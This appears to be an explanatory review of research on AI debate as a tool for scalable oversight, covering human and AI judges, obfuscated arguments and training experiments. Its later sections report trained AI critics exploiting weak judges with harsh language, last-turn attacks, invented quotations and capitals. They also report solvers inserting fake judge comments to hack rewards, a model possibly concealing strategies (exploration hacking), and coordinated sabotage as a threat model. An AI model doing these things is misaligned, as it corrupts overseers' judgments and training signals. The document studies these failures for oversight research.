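Irving and Askell say that, besides known answers, a fair test needs a plausible wrong answer, debaters who know more than the judge, and a judge who can check at least some facts. The liar also mustn't reveal the lie by hesitating or looking nervous, since an AI wouldn't.

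### Experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for the right or wrong answer to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it all. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with short excerpts the writers chose, and the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

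A false argument may be more convincing when nobody answers it, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. The judges were 16 of the best from a pilot, who had up to five minutes per verdict and could abstain. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

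In a later study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human debaters argue about the same kind of story. Judges could read only the short quotations that the debaters revealed. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions.

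In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters instead. Human judges who saw neither the story nor any arguments were right 60% of the time, and a debate raised this to 88%. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. This is encouraging because greater persuasiveness could equally have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer.

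### Knowing more and thinking better

These gains may not carry over to a judge who has all the information but can't understand it. When only the debaters can read a story, one accurate quotation may settle the question, because the judge can understand it once they see it. But a judge who has the whole of a long proof may still not know which step is wrong, or understand the step when someone points to it.

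Irving and colleagues knew that a hidden source was a stand-in for superior ability. Using one was practical in 2018, when AI systems were worse than people at most tasks researchers could have used. But hiding the source makes a debate partly a way of finding relevant passages. The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues supports this, since excerpts helped their judges but arguments didn't.

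Consultancy is also a weak baseline. In most of these experiments, the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is right half the time. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer. A test of whether debate helps should therefore also compare it with a judge deciding alone.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, though all their judges were AI models. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge the question directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. It sometimes made the judge less accurate, either because the judge was much weaker than the debaters or because it was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge.

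According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage, debate made no difference. This makes sense, because a debater can't point out a flaw it hasn't found. So a successful experiment with weak judges and well-informed debaters doesn't show how debate will work on questions that neither the judge nor the debaters can answer.

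### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people have no opinion about an obscure short story, but they often have one about the questions that overseers and voters face. People tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues listed this among their worries about debate. If Alice opens with something false that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind.

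Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19 and the climate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Some of their human judges held mainstream views and others were sceptics. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The judges would have heard a lot about both subjects beforehand, so it is hard to say how much they learned from the debaters.

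Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar subjects, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and controlled nuclear fusion. For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

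Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example about whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used the answers to ensure that roughly half of the judges began with a false general belief. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, said how confident they were, read a debate and answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and neither was told what the judge believed.

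The judges were English speakers from Prolific who had agreed not to look anything up. The paper reports 507 judges across five experiments, but the group sizes in its results add up to 493. The table shows the consultancy experiment and the three experiments in which judges read a debate and then answered the same question again.

| What the judges heard | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
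|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before talking to other judges | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before talking to two AI judges | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

The headline percentages are exactly consistent with a total of 92 judges. The answer to whether those judges improved differs from the answer to whether they ended up better than a coin toss.

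The judges very probably improved. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 changed it from wrong to right. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would have happened about 3 times in 1,000. The researchers ran many tests, which raises the chance that one will look impressive by luck. After correcting for this, they report P = 0.028.

But 57.6% isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. If 92 people guessed at random, their score would be at least this far from 50% about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%. The improvement looks large partly because these judges started at 41.3%, lower than any other group.

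The other two debate experiments strengthen the case. Their participants also gave a verdict after the debate, before any discussion. Across all three groups, 190 of 324 judges were right (58.6%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%), which guessing would rarely produce. Judges who read the same debate may make the same mistake, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater. The combined improvement is also smaller, at 10 points instead of 16, because the three groups together started at 48.5%.

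Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched, compared with 16% of those who started with the right one. If the judges had only lost confidence in their first answers, both groups would have switched at the same rate. Debate therefore improved discrimination, in the sense distinguished earlier from agreement.

Still, a method that leaves people wrong about 41% of the time would be a poor basis for supervising anything important. In the debate-only experiment, the judges who most needed help, those with a false general belief, improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, which is still worse than a coin toss. Those with a true general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

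The dishonest debaters also had an unusual handicap. To keep its arguments consistent, each debater had to defend both its statement and the general belief behind it. In the supersonic example, the dishonest debater had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, even though Concorde carried passengers for decades. A dishonest debater that could admit Concorde flew, and mislead the judge only about American policy, might have been harder to beat.

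Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges applied what they had learned to a related question. 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged another statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as when they judged the statement the AIs had debated. The interval again includes 50%.

### One adviser instead of two

Consultancy changed judges' minds even more often than debate did, but it did not make their answers more accurate. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one of the two statements and answered the judge's questions. Of 80 judges, 34 changed their answer, and slightly more of them switched from the right answer to the wrong one than the reverse.

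Judges' average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate-only experiment. Someone who relies on a fluent adviser may feel better informed without being any more accurate. Consultancy is close to how most people use chatbots today, except that an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time.

The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker than these results suggest. A statistically clear improvement in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the improvements differ. The final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, are close enough for chance to explain the gap. Comparing the changes in accuracy is fairer to debate. By a rough calculation from the counts in the table, debate-only judges improved by 19 points more than consultancy judges, with an interval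 from about 2 to 36. But the consultancy group had less room to improve, because it started 10 points higher and included more people with a true general belief.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debates. Of the judges, 28% said they were at least 85% sure, and 75% of those were right. An organisation could act on confident verdicts and send the other cases to an expert. It would have to keep checking that confidence still predicted accuracy, because an AI system that learned to make judges feel certain would make this filter useless.

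### Several judges

One remedy for unreliable judges is to combine their votes. After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, whose members never met, and counted each panel's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

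A majority vote helps for a simple mathematical reason. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, this gives 64.8%, but with p = 0.44 it gives 41%. Voting therefore improves accuracy when judges are right more than half the time and reduces it when they are right less than half the time. In panels where most members began with a false general belief, the majority was right 41.7% of the time after the debate. Choosing judges well matters more than having many of them, but it is difficult if nobody knows which general belief is false.

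Discussion didn't help in the same way. Another group of judges talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Participants who talked with two AI judges improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. On this evidence, a supervisor who wants several opinions would do better to collect them before people talk to each other.

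### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would probably use AI models to judge most training debates. Carro and colleagues repeated the debates with eight models as judges and got mixed results.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
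| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically clear. All eight models were more accurate before the debate than the human judges were after it, presumably because the models had seen many of the facts in training. A judge who already knows the answer can't become more accurate by hearing a debate, but can be misled by a debater who lies. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people judge arguments better than AI models do.

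The order of the arguments also swayed the smaller models. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42.4% when it came second. An AI debater trained against such a judge could win by exploiting this bias. The researchers exposed the problem by showing every debate in both orders.

To imitate people with mistaken opinions, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Debate weakened the belief's effect on some judges and strengthened it on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model may keep giving wrong answers because it is following its instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how it would revise a belief of its own.

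Panels of AI judges tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The drop came from panels where most judges had started with true beliefs. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, with invented personalities, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so they are less able to catch each other's mistakes. But the mixed panels varied in both model and personality, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

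### Is it harder to argue for a falsehood?

The experiments so far measure how often the judge reaches the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studies the debaters instead. A model that sincerely holds a false belief isn't lying when it defends that belief, so it may argue as well as an honest opponent. The researchers therefore needed to know what each model believed.

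Researchers gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it consistently, even when the question was rephrased, which left 145 questions. The models then debated these questions, sometimes arguing for their own beliefs and sometimes against them, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their beliefs.

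This supports the assumption behind debate, but the judge may have preferred those arguments because it already agreed with them, since language models learn from similar data and often share opinions. The questions also had no correct answers, so the advantage came from arguing sincerely, not from arguing for the truth. In a separate comparison of single arguments, an AI evaluator rated arguments against the model's beliefs higher in quality.

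The researchers described each judge as someone who disagreed with the model's own view. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour. A debater trained only to win would have the same incentive to defend whatever the judge wants to hear. The second speaker also had a significant advantage in debates where one model could read the other's argument before answering.

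Chess is useful for studying dishonest advice because games have a definite result. In 2023, users of LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI safety, played games of "Deception Chess". A weak player received advice from stronger players, some of whom wanted the weak player to win while others secretly wanted a loss. Unlike a judge who reads a single debate, the weak player has to decide repeatedly whom to trust and can see how earlier advice worked out.

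The game also shows when an honest adviser can win an argument. If a dishonest adviser recommends a move that loses the queen in two moves, an honest one can show the reply, and even a weak player can follow it. A move that slightly weakens the king's defences is much harder to refute, because the damage may appear only 20 moves later and the explanation depends on judgement that the weak player lacks. A dishonest adviser who understands this will recommend subtly bad moves and avoid obvious blunders. A few games between volunteers can't show how often this strategy succeeds, but an AI debater that practised against the same kind of judge thousands of times would have ample opportunity to discover it.

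## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win?

Training AI debaters to win makes their answers more accurate, at least in mathematics, but it also teaches them to exploit the judge. In the most encouraging experiment so far, debate kept a weak judge reliable for much longer than ordinary training on that judge's approval did. But the researchers had to limit how much one debater could write, and the judge was an AI model.

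### Asking for a debate or rewarding a win

Carro and colleagues instructed two copies of Claude to debate, but the debates did not change the model. The original proposal for AI debate was to train the debaters. After each debate, a learning algorithm makes the winner's choices more likely and the loser's less likely. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, suspect that many AI safety researchers have missed this difference.

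A model that has only been asked to debate argues in ways it learned in earlier training. Training it to win debates reinforces whatever persuades the judge. The judge usually stays the same during this training, while the debaters get tens of thousands of attempts. If bold type wins slightly more debates than plain type, the debaters will tend to learn to use bold type.

Researchers can imitate part of this search by having a model write many arguments and keeping the most persuasive one. This method finds only arguments the model already produces occasionally, whereas training can lead it to new ones. The earlier finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate came from selecting arguments, so it doesn't show whether training would have the same effect.

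As early as 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, as it might in the software, or resort to bribery or coercion.

### An error that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win even if the judge makes no mistakes. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can happen and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either debater can manage.

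Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Bob can use a computer to show quickly that the number isn't prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of a number like this.

A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root. Alice splits the range up to the square root in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of those claims is false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob has to guess which one to challenge. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob guesses again. After about 1,000 rounds, the disputed range contains a single number, which Alice says isn't a factor, and the judge checks by division. By then Bob has almost certainly guessed wrong at least once,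 and a single wrong guess leaves a range with no factor. Alice's last claim is therefore almost certainly true, and she wins the debate even though the original number isn't prime.

When Alice miscounted the primes up to 1,000, Bob could always work out which half contained the mistake. Here he knows there is a mistake but can't tell where it is.

Bob could solve this problem by explaining the quick test to a judge who can follow it, but not if his knowledge comes from experience. For example, an engineer who knows that every similar design has failed may be sure that a 500-page safety analysis is wrong, yet be unable to find the error. The judge can't just take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. Requiring him to locate the error lets long dishonest arguments win, but dropping that requirement would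 let him defeat long honest ones too.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, proposed a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe how it works:

1. Alice, the *prover*, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
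3. Alice picks the smaller claim on which she thinks Bob's probability is most wrong.
4. She breaks that claim down too, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to check.
5. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities turn out to be badly wrong, and Bob does best by making them accurate.

Suppose Alice now splits her range into 1,000 parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. That estimate is about right for every part, so Alice gains nothing by picking any of them. Bob can still reject her overall conclusion, because he knows that one of the claims is false.

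In theory, an honest prover who breaks a claim down properly can expect a positive reward, and a dishonest one who faces an accurate estimator can expect a loss. These guarantees require that the claim break down, in a manageable number of steps, into claims a person can check, and that both players play close to their best. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion.

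A chain of 1,000 independent steps is unstable if one false step would break it. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole chain has a 37% chance of holding. At 99.99% per step, it has a 90% chance. Even if Alice is honest and every step is true, Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance and reject her conclusion, and his error on any single step is too small for her to exploit. Suppose instead that she has five independent pieces of evidence and needs any three to hold. If each has an 80% chance, her conclusion has a 94% chance, and lowering each to 79% only reduces that to 93%.

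Nobody has shown that the questions people most want AI to answer have stable arguments. Researchers at UK AISI point out that the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, so it could be safe without being very useful. They also mention a loophole in which Alice might change a word's meaning from one smaller claim to the next, and a person who checks only the final claim wouldn't notice.

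Guan and Hou made what they call the first attempt to train models this way. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, on questions about long stories. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) replaced the person who checks the last claim. The training hardly worked. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward around or below zero. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims barely related to the main one, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

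Guan and Hou think the main problem is that a learning algorithm may not find the intended strategy even if the incentives are good in theory. They may be right, but a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't play this game, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Every version of debate ends with someone judging a claim, and people make mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win. Random mistakes are much less dangerous, because they should average out over training.

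A judge that scores better on a random sample of debates can be worse to train debaters against. Suppose one judge picks the wrong side in 10% of debates, whatever the subject. Honest debaters still win 90% of the time, so training still favours honesty. A second judge is wrong only about very small probabilities, which come up in 1% of debates, but it is always wrong about them. It scores 99% on a random sample. But debaters choose what to argue about, so a dishonest debater that learns to turn every dispute into one about very small probabilities will win every time.

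A jury can fix this if its members have different weaknesses. If one juror is bad at judging small probabilities, another at dates and a third at maps, any one trick fools only one of them, and the majority still gets the right answer. But if all three share the same weakness, the jury is as easy to exploit as a single judge. Adding jurors can make things worse if a trick fools most people, since majority voting helps only when jurors are usually right.

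AI jurors share a lot of weaknesses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated when all the jurors were the same model. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A standard formula gives the number of independent jurors that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between jurors, seven jurors are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.7 to about 1.35. Juries that mixed models from different companies also did worse than independent jurors would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that no jury clearly beat the best single judge. Of 83 items that one judging model confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three other models was also wrong on 82.

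So a jury of different models may still share weaknesses, although in Carro and colleagues' experiment only mixed panels of AI judges gained from discussion. Human jurors may also share biases, and recruiting people of different ages or professions won't help if nearly everyone has the same bias. Another option is to change what the jury hears. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, though the sample was small. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased.

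### Does a critic improve the reward?

Before using a weak judge's verdicts as a training reward, a developer would want to know whether debate makes them more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this without training any debaters. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate condition, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

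The researchers scored the judges, giving equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is particularly useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

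In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes. The judges in these pairs also checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. With so few pairs of models, it is hard to tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's own ability matters more.

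### Self-play on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan (2023) made an early attempt to train debaters, but it did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). As in the experiments without training, their debaters argued about stories hidden from the judges. Each debater was equally likely to have to defend the right or the wrong answer.

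The judge, which was also a language model, answered more accurately after the debaters were trained. But the debaters may partly have learned to find the right passage to quote. The researchers also assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model more likely to choose a correct answer.

### Better mathematics and a worse critic

Wells and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. A *proposer* solved competition mathematics problems and a *critic* attacked its solutions. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The judge's verdict determined the rewards, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

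The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on the correct answers. When Qwen itself was the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because Qwen could already judge these problems almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to exploit the judge. It attacked every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In debates with four turns, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The stronger judge developed the same problem more slowly.

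The way the algorithm calculates rewards probably explains why the proposer kept improving even as the judge got worse. The algorithm compares each of the proposer's attempts at a problem with the average of eight attempts. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, most correct solutions get no reward, but correct solutions still score higher on average than wrong ones. The proposer can therefore learn from a very harsh judge, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions slightly more often than wrong ones.

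Wells and colleagues call their results "signs of life". The main results come from one training run per condition, and they put more effort into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison without a critic. They also think the critic's behaviour follows from the rules, because the critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution and always speaks last.

### Keeping the judge reliable

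*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment at Google DeepMind with stronger models and harder problems. It compares debate with *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which a model replaces RLHF's human raters. *Reward hacking* here means that the model gets a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by improving its answers.

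The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
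|---|---|
| RLAIF (judge sees only the solution) | 72.6% |
| Debate (judge also sees a critique) | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the correct answers, though that gap was less than five points. More importantly, under RLAIF the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

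With debate, the solver did not develop this habit, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. This is an advantage because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

The critic's training had worse results. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the reward conflicted with the instructions, training led the models to follow the reward. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but after training both kinds behaved the same way. The researchers told one solver to give wrong answers. At first it sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

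The researchers also made the judge weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved. Such replies had made no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used untrained debaters, so they may matter only once a critic has learned to bluff.

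In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found that extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit. But they found no clear benefit from improving the critic along with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues say that training both is essential, because their early tests with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF. The difference in method may explain the disagreement, since Gould and colleagues selected the best of many arguments instead of training the debaters. If a fixed critic turns out to be enough, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking, because the critic would never learn new ways to exploit the judge.

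In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. Word limits worked here, but some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever verdict that was, but the critic learned very slowly.

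### What this leaves unknown about people

None of these training experiments used human judges. People might see through invented quotations, capital letters or a solver that pretends to be the judge, but debaters trained against people would then learn different tricks. Sympathy, impatience and respect for confident experts might be easier to exploit in a person than in a model. In some of the experiments, the AI judges were also closely related to the debaters, so they may have shared blind spots that people don't have, and people may have others.

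Testing this with human judges would be expensive. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, so a run of 100 steps had 51,200 debates and cost about $250. If a person needed ten minutes per debate, judging them all would take more than 8,500 hours. In practice, developers would have people judge a small sample of debates, train a model to imitate those judgments, and use the model to judge the rest. The debaters could then exploit any human mistakes the model copies, as well as any new ones it makes.

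### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI sketched one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagine an AI company that uses an AI system trained through debate for its own research. The system works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then holds several debates about the paper and uses it only if it passes them all. Afterwards, the company resets the data centre.

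Honesty here means giving correct answers. The argument needs four main claims, and the second depends on human judgement, which the table lists separately.

| What has to be true | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| Training has led the debaters to something close to the best possible play | Kenton and colleagues' debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, but may have missed better strategies |
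| The best play gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases | Solutions in mathematics became more accurate, but critics learned to mislead. Nobody in these experiments tested obfuscated arguments or stability |
| People's judgements contain few systematic errors | Carro and colleagues' human judges improved, but still made many mistakes, and the debaters had no training in how to win |
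| The system stays as accurate in use as in training | Not tested. The plan is to keep training it on debates while it works |
| A small number of wrong answers can't cause a disaster | Depends on the task and on the data centre's security, which these experiments didn't study |

The first condition is hard to check because a model could deliberately avoid a high-reward strategy, such as using a good counterargument that it is concealing from people, so that training never reinforces that strategy. This is called *exploration hacking*. From outside, the model would look like one that has finished learning. UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, although researchers have some early ideas.

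The last condition lets the case hold even if the system is sometimes dishonest. If the system takes 200 actions in a run and at most 1% are wrong, it should make about two bad moves, which is too few to carry out a plan to sabotage the research if that plan needs ten. But this reasoning fails if the system can concentrate its bad moves in one run or coordinate them across several. It also fails for any task in which a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, and UK AISI accepts that this probably includes the most dangerous uses of superhuman systems.

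UK AISI doesn't claim that current methods can support a strong case. Researchers could test the condition about human judgement now, by showing people debates about problems with known answers from before, during and after the debaters' training. If people became less accurate as the debaters improved, they would have the same weakness as the AI judges, and researchers could search the debates for the arguments that fooled them.

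## Can other AI systems help the human judge?

Other AI systems can make human judges more accurate, and in one of the best experiments they helped by giving the judge evidence instead of a verdict. AI critics learned to bluff when developers trained them to win debates. A helper with no side to defend has less incentive to bluff, but it can still be wrong, so the judge must also decide whether to trust it.

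### Models that point out flaws

A critic model reads a question and an answer, then describes what is wrong with the answer. It doesn't have to defend a rival answer. The approach relies on Leike's point that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI critic on summaries of stories and articles. With eight comments from the critic, people found about 50% more flaws in a summary than they did alone. They might have been accepting bad criticism, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The extra criticism was not much worse in quality. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't.

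The researchers also found that the model's written criticisms didn't include everything it detected. They had it choose between its own answers using either its numerical estimate of whether an answer contained a flaw or the severity of its written criticisms. The estimates picked out better answers than the criticisms did, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. An AI helper may therefore detect a problem that it never explains to the judge.

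OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what a good review should catch. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, though they typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

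But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters more often than people did. Reviews with more comments were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate reviews and keeping the one with the highest value of

quality score + bonus × number of comments

A reward model supplied the quality score. Raising the bonus catches more bugs but also produces more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for training. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

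OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on training data that a human rater had called flawless. Contractors who read its complaints confirmed a serious problem in 24% of cases, while raters who looked again without a critic found one in 6%. This comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that the critic had complained about, and the contractors had read each complaint before judging it.

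Automated critics have since entered everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems already write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) says that an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. ZenML, a software company, summarizes OpenAI's work in *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) and reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

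Positive reactions are weak evidence because they are another form of human approval. The 52.7% figure is somewhat better evidence, since changing code takes effort. Neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed, and according to ZenML, OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed bugs to reduce false alarms.

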